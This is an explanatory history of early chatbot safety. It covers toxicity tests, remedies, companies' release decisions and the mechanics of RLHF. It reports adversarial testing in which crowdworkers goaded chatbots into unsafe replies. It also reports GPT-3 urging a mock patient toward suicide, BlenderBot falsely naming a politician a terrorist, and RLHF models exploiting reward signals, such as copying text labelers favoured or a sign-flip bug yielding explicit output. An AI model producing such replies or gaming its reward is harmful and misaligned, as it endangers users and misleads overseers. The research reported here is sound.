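Sun and colleagues examined the effect of size in finished chatbots. They gave messages from their collection to DialoGPT, Facebook's BlenderBot and Baidu's Plato-2, drew ten replies to each, and used classifiers to identify unsafe replies. DialoGPT's share of unsafe replies rose from 23.8 percent for the small version to 27.9 for the medium and 28.5 for the large. Plato-2's rose from 18.0 to 19.5 percent with size, and BlenderBot's from 13.7 to 14.6. The smaller increases mean little given the classifiers' errors, but there is no sign that size made the chatbots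 safer. The researchers speculate that small models were more cautious and tended to give vaguer replies.

They also tried different sampling methods, including some that limited the software to the more probable tokens, and found little effect on safety. Many of the unsafe replies were apparently among the likely ones, so a developer could not solve the problem by excluding improbable tokens.

### Remedies before RLHF

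Microsoft filtered out threads containing offensive phrases before it trained DialoGPT. In the Reddit test, only 3.35 percent of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 39.59 percent of GPT-3's. DialoGPT gave about 6 offensive replies with profanity and 173 without, while GPT-3 gave about 154 with profanity and 235 without. Filtering seems to have removed most of the swearing but left most of the other offensive content, though the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

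*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) points out that filtering has another drawback, because a model that has never seen hostile messages has not learned how to answer them. Since chatbots often copy the user's words, it may repeat an insult back to the user.

Gehman and colleagues compared several other remedies on GPT-2. The last column of this table shows the share of non-toxic prompts that still led the model to write at least one toxic continuation.

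| Remedy | How it works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 48% |
| Control token | Training documents carry a "toxic" or "non-toxic" tag, and the prompt carries the "non-toxic" one | 44% |
| Word blocklist | The software never picks a listed slur or swear word | 43% |
| Vocabulary shift | The software raises the probability of tokens typical of non-toxic text | 39% |
| Further training | The model trains on more text, all of it non-toxic | 23% |
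| PPLM | A toxicity classifier steers the network's internal activity as it writes | 17% |

The blocklist did little because a model can easily build a toxic sentence from inoffensive words. PPLM has the best score, but it had fewer chances to fail because the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it instead of 25. They drew fewer because PPLM took 14 seconds to write each one, which would be a long wait in a conversation, while plain GPT-2 took 0.2 seconds. Further training on non-toxic text was the most practical of the effective remedies, but it still left nearly a quarter of the prompts with a toxic continuation.

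Xu and colleagues at Facebook describe a system in which a classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either one, the software sends a stock apology or changes the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, such as paddleboarding. The classifier has to catch toxic replies without flagging so much that the chatbot becomes tiresome. To train a better one, the researchers paid crowdworkers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies over 5,784 conversations. About 40 percent of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. Because the two sides took turns, roughly a quarter of the chatbots' replies must have been offensive.

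Anyone who downloads such a chatbot can leave the classifier out, so the same researchers also built the safe behavior into the model. In the training conversations, they replaced unsafe replies and replies to unsafe messages with changes of subject. They then trained the chatbot on the edited conversations by imitation alone, without a reward model. They report that it was safer than other existing chatbots and remained as engaging.

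Baheti and colleagues tried to reduce both offensive replies and agreement with offensive comments. They used classifiers to find Reddit replies that were inoffensive and neutral, and trained DialoGPT further on those. Human annotators then judged its replies to 250 offensive comments. Offensive replies fell from 26.0 to 18.4 percent, and agreement fell from 21.2 to 17.2 percent. The drop in agreement was only ten replies, from 53 to 43, and could well be chance.

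Training a chatbot only to avoid offensive replies could make it agree with offensive comments more often. When the researchers trained DialoGPT on inoffensive replies without regard to agreement, its rate of offensive replies fell from 29.6 to 16.0 percent in an automatic count over 500 threads, but its rate of agreement rose from 13.8 to 18.4 percent. BlenderBot, whose makers had fine-tuned it on polite and empathetic conversations, was the least offensive of the four chatbots that human annotators compared, at 13.6 percent, but it agreed with offensive comments the most, at 26.0 percent. Many of its replies began with "I know right?"

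The easiest way to reduce false answers was to write a better prompt. Lin and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging truthfulness raised the share of GPT-3's answers that were true from 20 to 58 percent. The share that were both true and informative rose only from 18 to 21 percent, so most of the gain came from noncommittal answers.

### From test scores to customers

*GLaM* gives a rough standard for a product, saying that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be very problematic. The remedies of the time left much higher rates on these tests, but the testers had mostly chosen prompts to provoke failures. Such prompts help testers find failures, but the resulting rates are a poor estimate of how many customers will encounter them.

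A chatbot's failure rate also depended heavily on the test. *Few-Shot Bot* (Madotto, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists results from a set of safety tests that Dinan and colleagues developed. There, a classifier flagged 72 percent of DialoGPT's replies to offensive messages, whereas human annotators in the Reddit test found 26 percent of its replies offensive. BlenderBot's rates were 25 percent with the classifier and 14 percent in the Reddit test. BlenderBot was less offensive than DialoGPT in both tests, but a maker could not have used them to tell how often either chatbot would offend.

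None of these studies measured real customer traffic. Lin and colleagues note that their questions did not come from a product in use, so a model might be more or less truthful in one than their results suggest. Dinan and colleagues note that tests like theirs can reveal particular errors but cannot prove there are no others. A company could learn how often its chatbot would fail with customers only by letting some of them use it.

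## What companies did with their early chatbots

Companies that built fluent Transformer chatbots between 2019 and 2022 had to decide who could use them before anyone knew how often the chatbots would fail. Microsoft and Google published research but mostly kept the working chatbots private. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and reviewed each proposed use. Meta opened its demonstrations to the public and got bad press for it.

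### DialoGPT and Meena

In November 2019, Microsoft published DialoGPT's parameters and training code without a decoder, the software that picks each token. Users need a decoder to get replies from a language model. Zhang and colleagues gave toxic outputs as the reason for leaving it out, and offered a live demonstration with toxicity controls by invitation only.

Anyone who wanted a decoder could easily get one. Zhang and colleagues leave writing a decoder to the user, but their project page links to several that outsiders had already written, one of them ten lines long. Adiwardana and colleagues at Google adapted an outside decoder to fit Microsoft's published description so that they could compare DialoGPT with Meena. Withholding the decoder code can't have prevented much toxic text. But it meant that Microsoft itself was not offering the chatbot to the public, and the project page includes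 a request not to attribute inappropriate output to the company. That distinction may have mattered a good deal to Microsoft after Tay, although Zhang and colleagues don't mention Tay.

Poor quality was probably not the reason. Human judges strongly preferred DialoGPT's replies to those of PersonalityChat, an older conversational model that Microsoft had already used in its commercial cloud service.

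Google was more cautious with Meena, which it described in January 2020. Meena scored 79 percent on the average of two measures, how often its replies made sense and how often they were specific to the conversation. People scored 86 percent, and the best existing chatbot in the comparison scored 56. Several of those existing chatbots were open to anyone on the web. But Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, wrote that Google would not yet release even a research demonstration because of the challenges of safety and bias. They said Google might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months.

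Google's published tests gave little basis for estimating the risk of offensive replies. Crowdworkers held about 100 open-ended conversations with Meena, each with at least seven replies from the chatbot, and had no incentive to provoke it. They judged whether the replies made sense but not whether they were safe. Even if 700 replies had all been inoffensive, the true rate of offensive replies could still have been 0.4 percent, or 4,000 per million.

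### GPT-3, one use at a time

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to a model and receive its continuation. OpenAI said it kept the model on its own computers instead of publishing it because sales would pay for research, few customers could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off anyone who misused it. It also admitted that it could not anticipate all the consequences, so it started with a private beta, a trial for selected applicants.

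Developers needed OpenAI's approval to release an application to the public. Reviewers asked who would use it, how risky it was, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially prone to misuse. It preferred applications that kept to one topic, limited the length of the output, filtered it, or had a person check it. By these criteria, a tool that drafts advertisements for an employee to edit is fairly safe, while a chatbot that will discuss anything is among the riskiest applications.

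This approach dealt with unpredictability commercially, without changing the model. OpenAI didn't need to know everything GPT-3 might write if it could keep it out of uses where a bad reply would do much damage. By March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. The first InstructGPT model had reached customers only that year, and it was trained without RLHF.

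### A mock patient and a text adventure

In 2020, Nabla, a health technology company, tested GPT-3 on several tasks it might do in a clinic. OpenAI's guidelines already classed healthcare as high-stakes and diagnosis as an unsupported use. Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire report in *Doctor GPT-3* that the model suggested a 7 p.m. appointment despite the patient's earlier 6 p.m. constraint. It could find the patient's charge for an X-ray in a four-page table, but could not add up the charges for several exams. In one diagnosis, it missed a blood clot in the lung. In a test of mental health support, a mock patient asked, "Should I kill myself?" and GPT-3 answered, "I think you should", as quoted in *GPT-3 Is No MD*.

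No real patient took part, and one exchange doesn't show how often such a reply would occur. But a clinic can hardly use a chatbot for mental health support if it cannot rule that reply out. Riera and colleagues contrast GPT-3 with ELIZA, whose fixed rules gave its programmers full control over what it could say. They also found that at a temperature of 0.9, the same input could produce opposite answers. Their verdict depended on the harm a bad reply could do as much as on the model, so they judged GPT-3 too inconsistent for medical use but nearly ready to make small talk with exhausted doctors.

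An unpredictable chatbot could be good business. In AI Dungeon, a text adventure by the Utah company Latitude, players typed any action and a language model continued the story. By 2021, that model was GPT-3. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, the game gained more than a million players within about six weeks of its launch in late 2019. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, said that programmers of an ordinary game start with nothing and add each possibility, while with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to add constraints. Players liked the freedom. Much of what the game generated was pornographic, which Walton said the company had not expected.

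In early 2021, Latitude learned that players of its game AI Dungeon were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models, insisted on filtering. Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, says the company had to choose between rushing out its own filter and adopting one from OpenAI that would also have blocked ordinary fantasy violence. Latitude chose to write its own, and switched it on in late April without telling players. The filter flagged harmless phrases such as "eight-year-old laptop". Players also learned that staff might read their private stories, and the game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. A rival, NovelAI, attracted more than 6,000 people to its discussion server within days.

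Members of the game's community then found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, and Latitude says OpenAI's base model contained some too. The game had therefore been generating forbidden content by itself, and Latitude had banned some players for passages they didn't write. Latitude gave this account in an apology and had a reason to share the blame, but its admission about its own training data went against its interests. The filtering and its secrecy seem to have damaged players' goodwill toward Latitude more than the model's unpredictability had.

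OpenAI was also surprised by how people misused its model. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI's review of its first two years of sales, says the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but also found people using GPT-3 for things like spam about dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs to hinder disinformation, but a pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations of its rules. Standard laboratory tests often missed the problems it saw in practice. The company also admits that it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and that it filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have.

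OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021. OpenAI (2021) credited progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, monitoring for misuse and reviews of applications before launch. Because these came together, we can't tell from the decision how much each one mattered. OpenAI still banned adult content, saying its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

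### Lee Luda

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, is often cited as a failure of early language models. The Seoul startup Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It drew more than 750,000 users in under a month, along with complaints about its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) reported that Scatter Lab suspended the service.

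This first version of Luda chose its replies from a database instead of writing them. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the database held 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service. Yoon (2023) also calls the system retrieval-based in *이루다 Overview*, a presentation from a language processing laboratory at Hanyang University. The system included Dialogue-BERT, and BERT models are Transformers that process text but do not normally compose it. We can therefore learn little from Luda about how next-token generators fail.

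Limiting a chatbot to a fixed list of replies does not make it predictable. A person reading one reply a second without sleep would need more than three years to read 100 million of them. Even then, the reader would miss replies that are harmless alone but offensive as answers to certain messages. Toxicity scorers failed in laboratory tests for the same reason.

Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, in April 2021. It found eight violations of data protection law. None of the findings that the Future of Privacy Forum describes concerned what Scatter Lab's chatbot, Luda, had said to users. Scatter Lab had taken about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of its other apps without valid consent, had not removed names, phone numbers or addresses, and had processed the data of more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' permission. It had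 also posted 1,431 messages containing identifying information to GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

The fine came to about 12 cents per user, and losing the product must have hurt the company more. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab decided to destroy both the database and the model, citing its users' concerns. Luda returned in October 2022 with a model that generated its own sentences, according to Seungjin Lee of the newspaper Asia Economy. Scatter Lab said in an interview, Daum's *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that it was training the new version to use only sentences that were not in its database. The company thus turned to generation partly to protect privacy, although generation had caused much worry elsewhere.

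### LaMDA

Google put far more work into making LaMDA safe than it had reported for Meena. Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers hold 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, totaling 48,000 turns. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive subjects, and some tried to make it break a written list of safety rules. Three other workers then checked each reply against every rule. A reply counted as safe only if, for every rule, at least two of the three found no violation.

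The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings, so the same model could both write replies and judge them. For each message, it drafted several candidates, and the software discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and sent the top one. The researchers also ran the judge over 2.5 million turns of existing conversation, kept the best 800,000, and trained LaMDA to imitate those. Human ratings thus selected what users saw and what the model copied, but there was no reinforcement learning.

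Fine-tuning helped a great deal. In one test, Google had LaMDA play Mount Everest for students. Crowdworkers found 65 percent of the fine-tuned model's messages helpful, compared with 18 percent for the pretrained version. When asked about the mountain's height, the pretrained version had told the user that they were probably not worthy of the information. Safety scores also rose but stayed well below those of the human crowdworkers. The ratings and other fine-tuning data amounted to less than 0.001 percent of the pretraining data.

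Thoppilan and colleagues nevertheless acknowledged that LaMDA was not ready. They warned of a "long tail" of inappropriate replies, many different kinds that each occur rarely. Most of their adversarial testers found common problems but missed rare ones, so training on the testers' conversations might not remove the rare ones. They had written their safety rules for American society, and their single safety score combined mild and serious violations. They described their work as a recipe for eventually building versions fit for production. In a blog post the same month, they called the search for a practical safety measure "very early work".

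These are the most detailed reasons for caution that Google published, and they appeared in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. That August, Google let some members of the public try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in structured scenarios. Like OpenAI's reviewers, Google dealt with the unpredictability by restricting what conversations could cover.

### Meta's public demonstrations

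Meta, the owner of Facebook, took the opposite approach that same August by opening its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet. Visitors had to acknowledge that it might make untrue or offensive statements. Within days, journalists had got it to repeat the false claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election and to criticize Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta called the offensive replies painful to see, but kept the demonstration running because it wanted the conversations for research.

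Meta also published a failure rate from use by the general public, which was rare at the time. Users who gave feedback had flagged 0.11 percent of about 260,000 replies as inappropriate, or fewer than 300. Many people don't flag bad replies, so the true rate was probably higher. Still, in laboratory tests designed to provoke it, the original BlenderBot had given offensive replies 14 to 25 percent of the time. The newer chatbot seems to have failed far less often with ordinary users than such tests would suggest, though a handful of its replies still made headlines.

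On November 15, 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Its website offered to write encyclopedia articles and literature reviews, but users soon got it to produce fluent nonsense, such as a history of bears in space, and made-up papers attributed to real scientists. Meta took the website down after three days, though researchers could still download the model. Galactica wasn't a chatbot, but it produced plausible falsehoods as the chatbots did, and these were especially harmful in a tool Meta had presented as an aid to science. ChatGPT appeared less than two weeks after Galactica's site closed.

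### Google's "reputational risk"

At a company-wide meeting in December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had already had LaMDA for a while. CNBC was the first to report the meeting. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* notes that CNBC did not disclose its source. The other published accounts cited here repeat CNBC's report.

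Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, said that because of "reputational risk", Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Entrepreneur. He and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that the company had similar capabilities to OpenAI's but that mistakes would harm Google more, according to BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*.

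Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explains that people rely on Google Search for facts, and that a chatbot spreading hateful or false claims under the Google name might make them doubt the search results too. Dean was particularly concerned about bias, toxicity and safety in anything connected with search, and said that some models already on the market "make stuff up" when unsure. But he also said that Google wanted language models to feature more prominently in its products. Until then, it had used them "under the covers", where users would not see their raw output. Pichai said that the company had a lot planned for the coming year.

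That same month, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told a conference that such technologies carried an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Curry (2022) adds in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* that regulators might step in if companies were careless.

### What a bad reply could cost

Reputation is the clearest shared concern in these cases, from DialoGPT's disclaimer to Dean's answer. Reputational risk is awkward to manage because the damage need not be proportional to the failure rate. Even if a company cuts offensive replies by 90%, newspapers can still report the ones that remain.

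Among these cases, regulators fined only Scatter Lab, which broke privacy law in how it collected and stored messages. Training its chatbot to behave better would not have helped. Companies that train models on public web pages or social media face a different version of this problem, because they have no user agreement with most of the people who wrote the text.

OpenAI handled the risk of physical or psychological harm mostly by forbidding the most dangerous uses. That works when a company approves each application. A company can't control the uses of a general chatbot this way, because someone who opens it to draft an email can also ask it about suicide.

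False statements about people got much less attention. Thoppilan and colleagues mention that someone might deliberately use a system like LaMDA to impersonate a person and tarnish their reputation, but a chatbot can also defame someone without anybody intending it. In 2022, a researcher asked BlenderBot 3 who was a terrorist, and it named Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament with no connection to terrorism. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI did not list defamation among their reasons for restricting DialoGPT, Meena or GPT-3, so claiming that fear of defamation lawsuits held those systems back would be hindsight.

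### Unfit technology or a company with more to lose

Google's caution could mean that chatbots were not good enough, or that Google was the wrong company to try them. Suppose that launching now instead of waiting would gain a company $G$. If the chatbot sends $N$ replies, a share $r$ of them is unacceptable, and each unacceptable reply costs the company $c$ on average, then launching pays only if

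$$G > N r c.$$

Dean's argument concerns $c$, which is larger for a company whose main product depends on trust. An incumbent may also have a smaller $G$, since its chatbot would take some questions away from its profitable search engine. Gizmodo suggests that ChatGPT might threaten that business. Protecting search is a sensible guess at Google's motive, but neither executive gave it as a reason in the published accounts, and executives explaining a delay to their own staff would naturally prefer to talk about responsibility.

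In 2020 and 2021, companies of very different sizes judged that a base model, or one with light safety training, was too unpredictable for unrestricted conversation with the public in their name, so protecting a large reputation was not the whole explanation. Some smaller companies were much bolder, but OpenAI, a startup in 2020, also refused to let customers build whatever they liked on GPT-3. Nabla stood to benefit from a working medical assistant but decided against using GPT-3. Google held Meena back almost three years before ChatGPT came out, when it had no comparable rival, and the doubts its engineers published about LaMDA were technical.

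By late 2022, companies no longer agreed on whether to release their chatbots. Meta, also a large incumbent, put BlenderBot 3 online as a research project and accepted the embarrassment it caused. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Google had not used RLHF on LaMDA, so comparing the two companies can't separate the effect of a smaller $r$ from that of a smaller $c$, and both probably played a part. Google released Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in early 2023, once waiting meant risking losing ground to a competitor.

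DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow suggests that RLHF was not enough to persuade a cautious company to release a chatbot. DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, described Sparrow in September 2022. It had trained Sparrow with RLHF, using human judgments of which replies were better and which broke Sparrow's rules, but did not release it. In early 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, The Decoder reported that Sparrow was only about to enter beta testing.

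## How RLHF works, step by step

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. They wanted to train software for goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down as a formula. Both companies used the method to train chatbots in 2022.

### From backflips to customers' prompts

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to repeat the behavior that earned high rewards. The score in a video game can serve as the reward, but many tasks, such as doing a backflip, have no built-in score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of clips of the program's behavior, each a second or two long, and asked them to pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict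 these choices, and the program used its predictions as rewards. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

The reward model saves labor because people don't have to judge all of the program's practice, which can take thousands of hours. In these experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of the program's behavior. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in wages, not much more than the $25 for computing. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons much easier to make consistently.

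Applying the method to language took longer. In the 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano recalls making a prototype in mid-2017 with a pre-Transformer language model. It didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger OpenAI team under Geoffrey Irving started work in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes that project. The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and labelers picked the best of four pieces of text. About 5,000 choices were enough to make the model continue stories more cheerfully or vividly. Summarizing was harder. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people. The researchers had told the labelers to penalize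 inaccuracy but not copying. They suspect that some labelers also used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their labelers more closely, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. In his essay, Christiano describes this work as polishing the method until it seemed "production-ready". Some of the team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which produced InstructGPT.

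### The labelers and their prompts

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. According to Ouyang and colleagues, applicants had to largely agree with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking replies, and write careful answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI also asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

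OpenAI then needed prompts that resembled what customers would type. Customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably because it was bad at following them, so the labelers wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on the labelers' answers, let customers try it on a web page called the Playground, and collected what they typed there. It notified customers that it might use their data for training. The researchers kept at most 200 prompts per customer and removed those containing personal information.

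The three stages of training used these prompts:

| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | Wrote a good reply to each |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | Ranked 4 to 9 replies to each |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Only about 8 percent of the customers' prompts were chat, while nearly half were requests to generate text, such as a story. InstructGPT was therefore a general instruction-follower that could also hold a conversation.

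Supervised fine-tuning comes first. It uses the same objective as pretraining, but trains on replies written by labelers instead of web text. The resulting model then drafts most of the replies that labelers rank for the reward model. Ranking uses labelers' time efficiently because a ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. With four to nine replies per prompt, each ranking contains 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,207 prompts must have produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, less any ties.

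Rankings also depend on what labelers are told to value. During training, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed that order because the researchers cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned from rankings that favored a helpful reply even when it was somewhat less truthful or safe.

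### Turning rankings into scores

The reward model starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model. Engineers replace the last layer, which outputs a probability for every token, with one that outputs a single number. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because it used less computing power and training a larger reward model could be unstable.

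Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the reply the labeler preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other one (the loser).
- The sum covers every pair in a labeler's ranking of $K$ replies to one prompt, and training averages the result over all the prompts.
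- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to reply $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs, which keeps prompts with long rankings from counting too much.

The term inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$. If one reply scores 1 point more than another, that probability is

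$$\sigma(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73.$$

A gap of 0 means the labeler has a 50 percent chance of picking either reply. The chance of picking the higher-scored reply is 88 percent with a gap of 2 and 95 percent with a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. When the gap is 1, the loss for that pair is 0.31 if the labeler picks the higher-scored reply and 1.31 if the labeler picks the other one, in which case training will tend to narrow the gap or reverse it.

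InstructGPT's labelers also agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, but the match is a coincidence because agreement between labelers is a different quantity. If two labelers each have a 73 percent chance of preferring a given reply, they will agree on only about 61 percent of such pairs, since $0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 0.61$.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every reply's score would not change the result. The reward therefore has no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable replies. If a labeler ranks nine bad replies, one of them still comes first. OpenAI shifted the scores so that replies written by the labelers themselves averaged 0.

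### Training the chatbot on the scores

In the last stage, software picks a customer's prompt at random, the language model writes a reply, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model, making the reply's tokens more likely if the reply scored higher than expected and less likely if it scored lower. Another network estimates the expected score. PPO also limits how much one adjustment can change the model, so that a few scores that are high by chance don't make it worse.

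For InstructGPT, the training as a whole makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\underset{\text{replies}}{\text{average}}\Big[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \Big] + \gamma\;\underset{\text{old text}}{\text{average}}\Big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\Big].$$

- $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$ after prompt $x$. Its parameters are $\phi$, and they are what the training changes.
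- $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model, where this training started, gives to the same reply.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\theta$ no longer changes.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.
- $z$ is a piece of the old text, meaning the text used in pretraining, and $\gamma$ sets how much that text counts.

The first average is over customers' prompts and the model's replies to them. The term with $\beta$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. If the model in training is ten times as likely to write a reply as the supervised model was, the reply loses $\beta \log 10$ points, or about $2.3\beta$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the replies of the model in training, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another.

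Without the KL penalty, a model that Ziegler and colleagues trained to continue stories cheerfully produced strings like "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The reward measured only cheerfulness, so the penalty was needed to keep the text readable and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the model from settling on one stock reply and keeps its replies similar to those the reward model was trained on.

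The term with $\gamma$ is the pretraining objective again. Without it, RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, such as those for reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some pretraining text reversed most of this decline, but strengthening the KL penalty did not.

RLHF trains a model to maximize its reward, even when the reward is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote natural English, but training now favored text that would score low. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only that, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

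RLHF took far less computing than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work by a machine that does $10^{15}$ calculations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model took 4.9, and reinforcement learning with the pretraining mix took 60, together less than 2 percent of the pretraining figure. These figures exclude the labelers' wages and the researchers' time. For the earlier summarizer, Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of hours of labeling and about 320 GPU-days (one graphics chip running for 320 days) to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model. This would be a large expense for a university, but a company that could afford GPT-3 could easily cover it.

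### One prompt and three replies

Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best possible result of this training when there is a KL penalty but no pretraining term. In the notation used above, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

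Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, one helpful, one evasive and one insulting. The numbers here are invented, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Reply | Before | Reward | Before × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 30% | 2 | 2.217 | 76.5% |
| Evasive | 68% | 0 | 0.680 | 23.5% |
| Insulting | 2% | −3 | 0.001 | 0.03% |

The third column of numbers adds up to about 2.898, which is $Z$, and dividing each number in that column by $Z$ gives the last column. Training reduces the insult from one reply in 50 to about one in 2,900. If a million people sent this prompt, about 20,000 would receive the insult before training and about 340 afterward.

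A model that always gave the helpful reply would earn more reward than the mixture in the table but score worse overall. Its reward would be 2 and its KL penalty would be $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$, for a score of 0.80. The mixture earns an average reward of 1.53 with a penalty of 0.47, for a score of 1.06.

This formula makes bad replies rare, but any reply the supervised model could have written remains possible because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is greater than zero for any positive $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 would cut the insult to about one reply in 340,000, and raising it to 2 would leave it at one in 340. The formula also can't produce a reply that the supervised model had no chance of writing.

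Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing reward with a KL penalty is mathematically the same as updating a belief. The starting model corresponds to the prior belief, and the reward corresponds to the evidence. They also show that maximizing reward without the penalty makes a model collapse onto a narrow set of outputs.

Actual training only approximates the formula. Ziegler and colleagues found that their model was still well short of the best possible reward after two million attempts, though more training closed most of the gap. Rare failures are probably the hardest to remove, because PPO learns from replies the model happens to write. At 2 percent, the insult turns up about 20 times in 1,000 tries, and training makes it less likely each time, whereas at 0.03 percent it usually won't turn up in 1,000 tries.

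### Which kinds of unpredictability this treats

RLHF is most effective at reducing a base model's uncertainty about what document it is continuing and who is speaking. Supervised fine-tuning repeatedly shows the model a bare request followed by a helpful assistant's reply, and RLHF gives it a high score for writing such a reply. The model learns to respond as the assistant by default, so its maker no longer needs a hidden script to introduce the assistant. Supervised fine-tuning alone produces part of this change.

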